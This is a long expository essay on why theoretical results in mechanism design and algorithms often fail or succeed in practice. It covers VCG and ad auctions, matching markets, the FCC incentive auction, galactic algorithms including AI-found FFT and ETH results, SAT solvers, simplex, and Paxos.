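These problems arise because the first bidder wants both licences or nothing. If that bidder were willing to pay $1 billion for each licence separately, the winners in the first example would pay $1 billion each. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that these problems can't occur when all bidders treat the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. A single bidder who doesn't treat them this way makes the problems possible. Telecom companies often don't, because a licence for one region can be worth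 more to a company that also holds the licence for a neighbouring region.

One proposed repair is to raise the winners' payments until no group of losers has offered the seller more. In the first example, the two winners would have to pay $2 billion between them, perhaps $1 billion each. But then the second bidder could bid only $0.5 billion and still win. Since nobody pays more than they bid, the third bidder would have to pay the other $1.5 billion. *On the Impossibility of Core-Selecting Auctions* (Goeree and Lien, 2017) points out that these prices are fair only relative to the bids, which may no longer be honest.

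Several governments have sold spectrum with the combinatorial clock auction, which adapts the Vickrey auction to a series of rounds with rising prices. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, found that bidders in this auction must make some decisions that can't affect what they themselves win or pay, but that they can use to make a rival pay more.

### Thirteen objections

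Michael Rothkopf, an operations researcher who had advised spectrum bidders, gave the most complete list of complaints in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (2007). He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever run a general VCG auction in real commerce. His objections cover five of the six gaps.

| Gap | Objections |
|---|---|
| Specification gap | The seller may earn so little that a loser can offer a better deal; in a market with many buyers and sellers, the organiser may pay out more than it takes in |
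| Model gap | Working out a value costs money; other people learn the winner's true value; the best bid today depends on tomorrow's auction; bidders conspire; one bidder uses several names; a buyer and a seller conspire against the organiser |
| Assumption gap | Bidders can't always finance what an item is worth to them; a bidder who is sure to lose may not bother to bid |
| Implementation gap | The auctioneer invents a bid |
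| Cost gap | Bidders have to value an enormous number of combinations; finding the best allocation can take too much computing |
| Adoption gap | None |

The paper's summary list has twelve entries, and the table reaches thirteen by counting the two kinds of missing revenue separately. The last row is empty because Rothkopf assumed that bidders are rational and left their mistakes to other researchers.

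The difficulty of running VCG auctions doesn't fully explain why they are rare. With 10 items a bidder has to value 1,023 combinations, and with 30 items more than a billion. Nobody knows a method that always finds the best allocation quickly, and the auctioneer has to solve the problem again for each winner to calculate the payments. An approximate solution isn't good enough, because the proof that bidders do best by bidding honestly requires the true maximum. But Ausubel and Milgrom note that Chile has bought school milk and London has bought bus services through auctions in which companies bid on combinations. Small VCG auctions would have been just as feasible, and people still chose other rules.

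A strategy-proof auction should spare bidders from guessing what others will do, but budget limits can force them to guess anyway. Rothkopf once advised a company that valued a licence at $85 million and could finance only $65 million. Such a bidder can bid all it has when one item is for sale, but may have no best strategy when there are two. Suppose company A values each of two licences at $1 billion but can't bid more than $1.2 billion, and company B bids $0.8 billion for one licence. If nobody else bids, A should try to win both. To do so, it has to bid less than $0.4 billion for a single licence, or the auctioneer will give one to A and the other to B. But if company C bids $1.1 billion for one licence, A can win only by bidding more than $0.8 billion for a single one. A therefore has to guess what C will do before it can choose its bid.

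The objection about disclosure depends on who sees the bids. Suppose a builder wins a government contract in a second-price auction with an honest bid of $100 million, and the next-lowest bid is $150 million. The government pays the builder $150 million, and the builder then has to negotiate with banks, unions and licensing boards that all know about the spare $50 million. Voters can also see when a winner pays the government far less than it bid. When New Zealand sold spectrum in second-price auctions, one company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

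Rothkopf refused to say which objection to VCG mattered most, comparing the question to asking which of 13 bullets had killed somebody. Ausubel and Milgrom chose the risk of low revenue, which they thought enough to rule out VCG for most practical purposes. This seems right for governments selling a few very valuable items that bidders want in combination. It is much less convincing for a seller making billions of small sales to people who want only one item at a time, which is where VCG finally found a use.

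### What advertisers pay

When someone searches the web for dog food, advertisers compete in an automatic auction for the places beside the results. In 2002 Google introduced the generalized second-price auction (GSP). The highest bidder gets the best place and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next place and pays the third-highest bid, and so on.

The generalized second-price auction, used to sell search ads, looks like Vickrey's auction, but it isn't strategy-proof, meaning that an advertiser can sometimes gain by misstating what a click is worth to it. For example, if one ad position brings 100 clicks and another brings 80, three advertisers might value a click at $10, $8 and $2. If all three bid honestly, the $10 advertiser wins the top position, pays $8 per click and makes a profit of 100 × ($10 − $8) = $200. If it bids $7 instead, it gets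 the second position, pays $2 per click and makes 80 × ($10 − $2) = $640.

VCG removes this temptation. By taking the top place, the first advertiser deprives the second of 20 clicks worth $8 each and the third of 80 clicks worth $2 each. It pays the total value of those clicks, $320, and makes a profit of $680. In second place, its profit would be only $640.

*The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014), co-written by Google's chief economist, reports that Google seriously considered switching to a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction a few months after it launched its generalized second-price (GSP) ad auction. It shelved the idea partly because its engineers were busy with the fast-growing GSP auction and VCG was harder to explain. Advertisers, who had learned to bid below their true values, would also have had to raise their bids. In theory the two auctions earn about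 the same once everyone has adjusted, but Google's revenue would have fallen if it had switched and advertisers had kept their old bids.

Facebook did adopt VCG for its ads, according to Varian and Harris. In 2012 Google also introduced a version for ads that match the text of a web page. By then Google wanted to do more than rank ads. For example, it wanted to be able to drop three mediocre ads from a block of four and show the one very relevant ad in a larger size, and VCG provided a way to price any such arrangement. The elegant design turned out to have many awkward special cases, and the system Google launched was not a pure VCG auction. Varian and Harris thought it worked well and that most of the usual objections didn't apply to it.

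Exchanges used to sell display ads, such as the banners on news sites, in ordinary second-price auctions. The industry gradually moved to first-price auctions, in which winners pay what they bid, and Google announced its own move in March 2019. *Simplifying programmatic* (Cox, 2019) explains that a single ad could by then pass through several auctions with different rules. *An update on first price auctions for Google Ad Manager* (Bigler, 2019) adds that Google's own system might run two different auctions for the same ad.

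Auctions run in a chain can lose the properties each has on its own. Suppose an exchange holds a second-price auction, receives bids of $10 and $4, and enters its winner in a final auction at $4, the second-highest bid. Another exchange enters an advertiser at $5 and wins, although the first advertiser would have paid $10. Rothkopf made a similar objection about sequences of auctions.

In Google's tests, first-price auctions kept website owners' total revenue the same or raised it slightly. By December 2019 all the traffic on its ad exchange used first-price auctions, according to Google (2019). This change didn't affect ads on Google Search or YouTube. AdSense, which also places ads on other people's websites, finished switching to first-price auctions in November 2021.

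In a first-price auction, bidders have to work out how far below their true value to bid, which Vickrey's design was meant to spare them. But AdExchanger's *Google switches to first price auction* reports that most exchanges had switched before Google, and that buyers were already using algorithms to work this out. Strategy-proofness is less useful to a bidder whose software handles the strategy. A first-price auction is also easy to check, because the winner can compare the bill with their bid.

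In a second-price auction, the winner has to trust the auctioneer to report the second-highest bid truthfully. On 31 August 2026, the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it told advertisers for years that winners paid one cent more than the next bid, but secretly added a surcharge from 2019. By 2024, winners of its main type of auction were allegedly paying their own full bid about 80% of the time. The complaint quotes an internal document about an "invented auction participant", which is the false bid that Rothkopf warned about. After asking how the pricing worked, one advertiser bid $5 on every keyword, according to PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*.

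Amazon replies that its auction uses reserve prices, as others in the industry do, and that since 2018 its main advertising tool has described a bid as the most an advertiser could pay. By its account, it estimates what each placement is worth and calls this estimate the soft reserve. A winner who bids more than the soft reserve pays the soft reserve, and a winner who bids less pays their own bid, as in a first-price auction. If the soft reserve is $6 and a bid of $3 would have won, an advertiser who values a click at $5 and bids honestly pays $2 more than necessary.

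Amazon also argues that advertisers respond to results, not to descriptions of auctions. Average winning bids fell by half between 2019 and 2025. Amazon attributes the fall to its growing preference for relevant ads over high bids, but advertisers gradually learning that honest bidding was expensive could also explain it. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

Facebook faces a similar claim about an accident. A gym in South Carolina alleges that a mistake in a 2013 software update made the company charge winners an amount between their own bid and the second-highest bid, until at least 2017. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Claims It Overcharged Advertisers* reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2026. If the gym is right, one of the best-known VCG auctions was not charging VCG prices when Varian and Harris wrote about it. Advertisers often can't tell which type of auction they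 are bidding in, and AdExchanger (2025) describes a campaign by large advertisers to get Google, Meta and Amazon to disclose this.

### Applicants who turn down money

Markets for school places and medical jobs can't use prices to encourage honesty, but they have a strategy-proof mechanism of their own. In deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, applicants and programmes submit ranked lists and a computer does the following:

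1. Each applicant applies to the first programme on their list.
2. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected applicant applies to the next programme on their list, and programmes can drop people they were keeping if they prefer a new applicant.
4. When nobody has anywhere left to apply, the provisional places become final.

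Applicants lose nothing by listing an ambitious programme first. If it rejects them, their second choice will consider them exactly as if they had listed it first, because no place is final until the matching ends. They should therefore list programmes in their true order of preference.

It is usually hard to tell whether participants report their true preferences, since nobody else knows what those are. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found an exception in the Israeli system for graduate places in psychology, which they had helped design. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The scholarship has no conditions and looks good on a CV, and nobody outside the system sees the rankings, so it is hard to think of a reason to prefer the place without the scholarship.

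In 2014 and 2015, 704 applicants submitted lists that could reveal this mistake, and 137 of them (19.5%) made it. About half of these left the funded place off their list, and the rest ranked it below the unfunded one. The organisers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was the best strategy. As a share of all lists, including those that couldn't reveal the mistake, the figure is about 7%. The true rate of misreporting could be much higher than either number, because the method detects only one kind of misreporting.

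Ran Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó later found the same behaviour in Hungarian college admissions, where many applicants passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars.

Surveys and experiments have also found that people misreport their preferences. Alex Rees-Jones asked American medical students about the lists they had submitted to the national matching programme, and 17% of the 579 who answered said their list was not their true order of preference. Only 5% gave a strategic reason. The other 12% mentioned reasons such as family and location or said they had made a mistake, so some of them may have understood the question differently. In a laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez, about 30% of participants misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance. The Israeli evidence is more persuasive because laboratory stakes are low and participants have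 little time to think.

Weaker applicants misreport more. In Israel, applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to make the obvious mistake. Hassidim and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people received a hint about their place in the queue before ranking prizes. They estimated that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport after the worst hint as after the best. Those who misreported lost, on average, about a third of what participants typically earned.

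The researchers think that most of these people misunderstand the rules. Someone who expects to be rejected may think that ranking an unlikely option highly wastes a place on the list, which was true under many older admission systems. Some people may also prefer not to hope for a scholarship they are unlikely to get. Many of the mistakes are harmless, since a person with no chance of a scholarship loses nothing by leaving it out. But some of the Israeli applicants did lose money this way, and the mistakes also mislead researchers, who often treat the lists as a record of what people want.

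Rothkopf's list omits this adoption gap. The theorem shows that honesty is optimal, but that has no effect unless applicants believe it.

### Making the best strategy obvious

Some strategy-proof mechanisms are easier than others for participants to recognize as strategy-proof. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Deciding when to drop out is mathematically the same as choosing a bid in a sealed second-price auction, yet people in experiments play the ascending version much better. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) formalizes this difference by defining what makes a mechanism "obviously" strategy-proof.

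A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where another strategy first differs from it, the worst result you can get by following it is at least as good as the best result you can get by deviating. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy.

Suppose an item is worth $10 to you and the price in an ascending auction has reached $6. If you quit, you get nothing. If you plan to stay until $10, you get nothing at worst, so you don't have to think about the other bidders. In a sealed second-price auction, you might consider bidding $11 instead of $10. A bid of $11 might win at $5, and a bid of $10 might lose, so the best result of the wrong bid is better than the worst result of the right one. To see that $10 is still better, you have to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids, and many people don't.

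Li tested three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory. Both mechanisms in a pair should produce the same results, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, people played the best strategy significantly more often under the obvious version, even after they had played five rounds and seen the results. In one pair, the less obvious version had people submit ranked lists, and nearly 30% of those lists misstated their preferences.

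Obvious mechanisms also require less trust. Li proved that they are exactly the ones an organiser can run by making only promises that each participant can check from what they personally see. An auctioneer at an ascending auction might still invent a rival to push up the price, but your best response would still be to stay in until the price reaches your value. In a sealed second-price auction, you should bid less if you suspect that the auctioneer will invent a bid just below yours.

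Many useful mechanisms have no obvious version. Li showed this for top trading cycles, a method for exchanging things like houses without money, whenever three or more people take part. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that deferred acceptance has no obvious version in general either, so the Israeli match can't simply switch to one.

Making a mechanism obviously strategy-proof doesn't always help people use it. Arribillaga and colleagues devised an obviously strategy-proof way to share out a limited supply, but people in the laboratory did no better with it than with the ordinary method. Other features also affect how easy a mechanism is to use. *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2018) compared two strategy-proof ways of assigning goods at random, and letting people choose in a random order outperformed top trading cycles.

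### The economist as engineer

Alvin Roth, who led the redesign of the American medical match, argued in his 2002 paper *The Economist as Engineer* that designing markets takes something like engineering. He compared it to building a suspension bridge, where simple physics is indispensable but the builder also has to know about metal fatigue and wind. Roth wanted economists to use computation and experiments to handle the complications that the theory leaves out.

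The main complication in the medical match was that many couples graduate together and want jobs in the same city. A good match should be stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. The deferred acceptance algorithm always finds a stable match when everyone applies alone, but when couples apply together, a stable match may not exist.

In a small example, two hospitals, City and County, have one job each. Ann and Ben will accept jobs only as a pair, with Ann at City and Ben at County. Carl would take either job but prefers City. City prefers Ann to Carl, and County prefers Carl to Ben.

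- If Ann and Ben get the jobs, Carl and County would rather have each other.
- If Carl works at County, City has a vacancy and Carl would rather go there.
- If Carl works at City, then City would rather have Ann, and County has a vacancy for Ben.

When couples apply for hospital jobs together, there may be no stable match, meaning one that no applicants and hospitals would abandon for each other. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson wrote an algorithm that handles couples by looking for such conflicts and trying to repair them one at a time. No theorem guaranteed that it would succeed, so they tested it on the preference lists from previous years, and it found a stable match each time. They also used these lists to settle an old argument about whether the algorithm should have doctors apply to hospitals or hospitals apply to doctors. The choice affected about one applicant in a thousand. The new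 system has matched American doctors since 1998.

The Israeli psychology match needed a similar adaptation. The departments' rules for choosing students violated the substitutes condition, which the standard theory of matching also relies on. *Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2017) reports that accommodating those rules was critical to the design's success, and that both applicants and departments received the new system well. Evidently, a mechanism can greatly improve on what it replaces even if a fifth of the people who could make an obvious mistake make it.

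The largest example is the American incentive auction of 2016 and 2017. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted to buy broadcasting rights from television stations, move the remaining stations into fewer channels, and sell the freed spectrum to mobile phone companies. Nearby stations interfere with each other if they share a channel, so the new channel assignments had to satisfy millions of restrictions.

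For a VCG auction, the FCC would have had to find the cheapest set of stations to buy out, then solve the problem again for each winner with that winner left out. Even the first step was far beyond what any computer could do. Good approximations would not have helped, because each payment is the difference between two large totals. If the totals are around $10 billion, a 1% error can make a payment wrong by $100 million, which is more than the roughly $57 million the average winner eventually received.

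Paul Milgrom, Ilya Segal and their colleagues designed an auction that never has to find the best set:

1. The FCC offers each station a high price for going off the air.
2. The offers fall from round to round. A station can refuse at any time, and then it keeps broadcasting.
3. Before lowering an offer, a computer checks whether that station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside all those that have refused.
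4. If it can't fit, its offer stops falling and it sells at that price.

The third step is also a hard problem, though much easier than finding the best set. The FCC used a specially built solver, and if it ran out of time, the auction assumed the station couldn't fit. The FCC might then pay a station somewhat too much, but no station that stayed on the air would be left without a channel. The owner of a single station only needed to know whether the current offer was more than the station was worth to them, so the auction was obviously strategy-proof for these owners.

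Because of this simplicity, the efficiency theorem no longer applies, and the auction isn't guaranteed to buy the cheapest set of stations. But the FCC could still keep it from losing money. At its first and most ambitious target, the stations wanted about $86 billion and the phone companies offered about $23 billion, so the FCC reduced the target and tried again. The fourth attempt succeeded, with the phone companies paying nearly $20 billion and 175 stations receiving about $10 billion.

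The guarantee of honest bidding did not extend to companies with several stations. Such a company could keep one station out of the auction, which left less room on the remaining channels and could raise the price the FCC paid for its other stations. Investment firms bought dozens of stations in the years before the auction, and the economists Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim, Michael Sinkinson and Peichun Wang argue that this strategy could have been very profitable for them.

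## Why are the fastest algorithms often never used, and hard problems often solved anyway?

During the US incentive auction, software had to check repeatedly whether a television station still fitted into the remaining channels. Theorists class this problem as hard, yet the software usually solved it in time. By contrast, some of the fastest known algorithms are useless on any computer that anyone could build. Both facts have to do with what theorists mean by "fast" and "hard".

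Theorists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, an approach called asymptotic analysis. If an algorithm takes 3n² + 50n steps, they keep only the n². They drop the 50n because it hardly matters when n is large, and the 3 because it depends on what one machine can do in a step, so the result still holds on a different computer.

Asymptotic analysis leaves out much that affects how an algorithm performs in practice. An algorithm that takes 1,000n steps is asymptotically faster than one that takes n² steps, but it is slower for every n below 1,000. Fetching a number from main memory can take a hundred times as long as adding two numbers already in the processor, yet the analysis often counts each as one step. It also usually assumes exact arithmetic, while real computers round. Theorists tend to report the running time on the worst input of each size,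 which may look nothing like the inputs people have.

### Multiplication in fewer than n log n steps

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. A faster method starts from the column totals. For 1234 × 5678, these are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. The last is 4 × 8, the one before it is 3 × 8 + 4 × 7, and so on. Carrying the tens leftwards gives 7,006,652.

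The Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a mixture of waves, lets you compute the column totals in fewer steps. You transform both lists of digits, multiply the results entry by entry and transform back. James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT) in 1965. It needs about n log n steps, where log n is the number of times you can halve n before you reach 1.

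Multiplication itself is slightly harder, because the numbers inside the transform also have to be multiplied. Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, reduced it to n log n steps, which confirmed a conjecture from 1971. Lemire (2019) objected that such a formula doesn't measure how fast an algorithm runs. He estimated that this method, a so-called galactic algorithm, might become practical only for numbers with more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

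Most experts thought that n log n was the limit. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that beat it for both problems. The one for the Fourier transform takes about n(log n)<sup>1 − ε</sup> steps, where ε is 10<sup>−13</sup>. Even if each step were as fast as a step of the FFT, the algorithm would save 1% of the work only when n is so large that log n has more than 40 billion digits.

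Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) explains in *What AI math is like* that the multiplication algorithm arranges its numbers in a grid with many dimensions and works along all of them at once. This saves a little computation if there are enough dimensions and enough grids to process together. The length of each side is a different prime number, so a grid with only ten dimensions has at least 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 29 entries, or about 6.5 billion.

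These results astonished specialists, who did not expect anyone to use them. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, the applied mathematician Cook (2026) called the Fourier result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now". In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) didn't expect anyone to deploy it soon either, but thought that people who harp on this misunderstand mathematical progress. He thought mathematicians would find other uses for the new ideas, including practical ones, once they understood them.

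For multiplication, ε is even smaller, at 2<sup>−182</sup>. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, still called the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous". The previous big advance, in 2007, had saved less than a factor of log log n, which any fixed power of log n, however tiny, eventually outgrows. Harvey is right by the standard of the field, but programmers can ignore the improvement because it becomes large only for inputs far bigger than any they will handle.

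### What the best possible Fourier transform would save

Cook had wondered whether the tiny crack would grow, and seven weeks later it did. On 24 November OpenAI proved that a linear circuit can compute the Fourier transform in about n√(log n) steps, and that no linear circuit can do essentially better. Each step in such a circuit takes two numbers already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results.

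For a million numbers, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. Ignoring constant factors, the new circuits could therefore be at most about 4.5 times as fast as the FFT. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, points out that OpenAI's paper gives no explicit constants for its method. If the new method's constant were ten times worse, it would win only when √(log n) is greater than 10, so n would have to exceed 2<sup>100</sup>:

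| n | FFT: n log n | New: n√(log n) | New, with a constant ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) | 21 million | 4.7 million | 47 million |
| 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) | 44 trillion | 7 trillion | 70 trillion |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>32</sup> |

All the world's computers together could not store 2<sup>100</sup> numbers.

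The linear circuit model also leaves out rounding. Mathematicians had proved long before that n log n steps are necessary, but only for restricted circuits. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof assumes that no constant in the circuit is larger than 1, and a later proof by Nir Ailon limits how much the calculation can magnify small errors. A circuit that beats n log n has to break these restrictions, but programmers have good reasons to keep them, because computers round numbers. A typical computer stores about 16 digits of a number, so if it adds 1 to 10<sup>17</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>17</sup>, it gets 0. Maier notes that the constants in the new circuits may be huge or numerically delicate. He also notes that the model doesn't count memory access or moving data, which take up most of the time in a real FFT. He expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

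How well an algorithm fits the hardware can matter more than how many steps it takes. *FlashFFTConv* (Fu, Kumbong and colleagues, 2023) studied AI models that use FFTs to process long sequences in about n log n steps. These models ran more slowly than the best Transformers, the usual design for language models, even though a standard Transformer compares every item with every other and so needs about n² steps. The FFT made poor use of the special units that graphics chips have for multiplying matrices. Fu and colleagues rearranged the calculation to fit the chip and made it up to 7.93 times as fast, a larger speedup than the best possible circuit could guarantee at a million points.

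Matrix multiplication has a similar history. The obvious method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs 18 additions instead of four. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix lowers the exponent to about 2.81. Strassen's method uses fewer operations than the obvious one for matrices with more than about 15 rows, but on real machines it usually becomes faster only at hundreds or thousands of rows, largely because of memory traffic. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how the exponent fell to about 2.371 by 2024, and how OpenAI then proved in 2026 that the true value is exactly 2.25. For 10,000 rows, going from 3 to 2.25 would divide the work by 1,000 if the constant factors were equal. Maier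 doesn't expect the result to change practical computing, because the exponent doesn't determine those factors.

### Solving a hard problem with a million variables

Some algorithms with terrible guarantees are in daily use, including those for satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of rules can all hold at once. Each rule requires at least one of its conditions to hold, such as "a is false or b is true". A school can write its timetabling problem in this form, and a chip designer can use it to check whether any input would make two versions of a circuit produce different outputs.

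A SAT problem with n true-or-false variables has 2<sup>n</sup> combinations to try. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. "Fast" here means polynomial, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Most theorists believe no fast method for SAT exists.

Engineers nevertheless give SAT solvers formulas with millions of variables and often get an answer. A modern solver guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences. Suppose it guesses that a is true, and the rules are:

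- a is false or b is true
- b is false or c is true
- b is false or c is false

The first rule forces b to be true. The second then makes c true and the third makes it false, which is a contradiction. The solver traces the contradiction to b and adds a new rule, "b is false". If it had already guessed values for 500 other variables unrelated to the contradiction, the new rule stops it from reaching the same contradiction again under other combinations of those guesses.

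The theory still holds for these solvers. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that this kind of reasoning needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes, one to a hole. With 30 pigeons the formula has only 870 variables, but a solver without special methods for counting won't finish in any reasonable time. Formulas from industry seem easier because a few decisions settle most of the other variables, and the parts of a circuit or a timetable affect each other only slightly. But nobody has a measure of this structure that reliably predicts how long a solver will take, so users have to run the solver to find out.

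### The slow method that people kept

Airlines and refineries use linear programming to maximize profit from limited resources when the profit and the limits can all be written as simple sums. The limits define a flat-sided region of possible plans, and if there is a best plan, at least one is at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until no neighboring corner is better.

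In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which this takes absurdly long. A small version asks for the largest value of 100x + 10y + z, where x, y and z can't be negative and

x ≤ 1

20x + y ≤ 100

200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000

The best plan is z = 10,000 with x and y at zero, which is one edge away from the starting corner, where all three are zero. But Dantzig's rule increases the variable that adds the most per unit, so the method starts with x. It ends up visiting all eight corners, and the total goes from 0 to 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100, 9,900 and 10,000. On the same construction with 50 variables, the method takes more than a quadrillion steps.

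In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another approach, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in polynomial time. It surrounds the possible solutions with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and checks the centre. If the centre breaks one of the limits, the method discards the half on the wrong side and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With 1,000 variables, each step is only guaranteed to reduce the volume by about 0.05%, and actual progress tends to be nearly as slow. The simplex method usually needs only a few times as many steps as there are limits, so people kept using it. (Narendra Karmarkar found a method in 1984 that was polynomial and also fast in practice. Commercial software now generally offers descendants of it alongside simplex.)

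It took theorists until 2001 to give a convincing reason for the success of simplex. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the input and then chance alters every number in it slightly:

smoothed cost = the highest average number of steps, after a small random change, that any input can produce

If the random change is zero, this is the ordinary worst case. If it is very large, the adversary's choice hardly matters and the result is an average over random inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed running time of one version of simplex is polynomial in the problem's size and in 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the change. Bad inputs exist, but a little noise destroys them. In the 50-variable version of Klee and Minty's problem, the numbers in the profit formula range from 1 to 10<sup>49</sup>, and an error of a millionth of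 the largest would be at least as large as all but the largest few.

This is only a partial explanation. The version of simplex in the theorem chooses its edges by a rule that practical software seldom uses. The first bound also grew with the 86th power of the number of limits, which made it too large to be a useful prediction until later proofs improved it. Real problems contain many exact zeros, for example because most flights don't involve most airports, and random noise would unrealistically replace these zeros with small nonzero numbers. The idea is also harder to apply to SAT, because a variable that is either true or false can't change slightly.

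### Can theory predict a real program?

In June 2025, the computer scientist Micah Beck argued in *Communications of the ACM* that universities should teach practical computer engineering separately from formal computer science, which "may never model it well enough to be predictive" in the way physics is. One of his examples was quicksort, which is used more than sorting methods with better guarantees, even though it takes about n² steps to sort n items in the worst case.

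The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow replied in *Defending Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, and divides the others into those below and those above it. Theorists have long known that this takes about n log n steps on average, and that choosing the pivot at random gives the same average for every input. Some standard libraries use a hybrid called introsort, which has quicksort's speed and a good worst case. Beck had also mentioned a theorem that nobody can build a completely reliable network out of an unreliable one, although textbooks call TCP reliable. Fortnow answered that TCP's designers allowed for failure because of that theorem. He agreed that theory can't predict perfectly how a program will behave, but said that engineers use physics even though it can't predict the world perfectly either.

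Fortnow has the better argument on the examples Beck chose. He also names a stronger example Beck could have used, the algorithms that solve many NP-complete problems efficiently in practice. For these, he claims only that theory helps people find good heuristics and recognise when a problem might be hard. That isn't enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a solver will finish on time. Here Beck seems right about theory today, though not necessarily right that this will never change.

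### Hardness results have conditions too

A proof that something is impossible, like a proof that a program is safe, depends on its assumptions. Morgenstern proved that the FFT is essentially optimal if the constants are small. Klee and Minty proved that simplex is slow on certain inputs if it follows a certain rule. Many results in complexity theory show that a problem is hard if some other problem is.

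For almost thirty years, the other problem was often 3-SAT, in which each rule offers three choices. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers used it to prove that many known algorithms were close to the best possible. For instance, the obvious way to find k people who all know each other in a group of n is to try every set of k, which takes roughly n<sup>k</sup> steps. If the hypothesis is true, no method can do much better as k grows.

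In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves the exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic's model Claude independently found another. Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the conclusions people drew from the hypothesis may still be true, but they no longer have proofs. The new algorithm also doesn't improve on existing methods for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

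Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination of values for the variables when a formula has fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses (the rules of the formula). Every formula that will ever fit into a computer is smaller than that, so engineers will keep using existing solvers, which could already handle millions of variables before the claimed refutation.

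## Which theoretical ideas did reach wide use, and what had to change on the way?

Paxos, the protocol that IronFleet implements, keeps a group of computers in agreement when some of them crash. Leslie Lamport published it in 1998, and many of the most critical distributed systems depend on it, according to the Harvard course notes *Paxos*.

Suppose five computers have to agree on the next entry in a shared log. One of them becomes the coordinator by picking a number higher than any it has seen and asking the others to ignore coordinators with lower numbers. Once a majority has promised this, the coordinator proposes an entry, which is final when a majority has accepted it. If the coordinator crashes, another takes over with a higher number. Each computer that promises to follow the new coordinator also reports the last entry it accepted, and the new coordinator must propose the most recent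 of these. Any two majorities of five share at least one computer, so the new coordinator always receives a report of any entry that is already final.

### What a page of pseudocode left out

Google used Paxos to replace a buggy commercial database inside Chubby, a service that many other Google systems relied on. The description of Paxos fits on a page, but *Paxos Made Live* (Chandra, Griesemer and Redstone, 2007) reports that Google's version took several thousand lines of C++.

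Some of those lines handle data lost from disks. The proof assumes that computers keep a record of their promises, but disks fail and operators sometimes erase them. Suppose computers 1, 2 and 3 accept entry A, which makes it final, and computer 3 then loses its disk. A new coordinator that gets replies only from 3, 4 and 5 finds no record of A, and those three can then accept B. Google's engineers therefore kept a computer with a damaged disk from voting until it had observed one complete round that began after its recovery started.

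Other lines of code are there for speed. In basic Paxos, even reading the data takes a round of messages to check that the other computers haven't replaced the coordinator. Google's version gives the coordinator a lease, a period in which the others won't accept a different coordinator, so it can answer at once. Leases need roughly accurate clocks, which Paxos doesn't require to keep the computers in agreement. As a precaution, the coordinator treats its lease as over a little before the others do.

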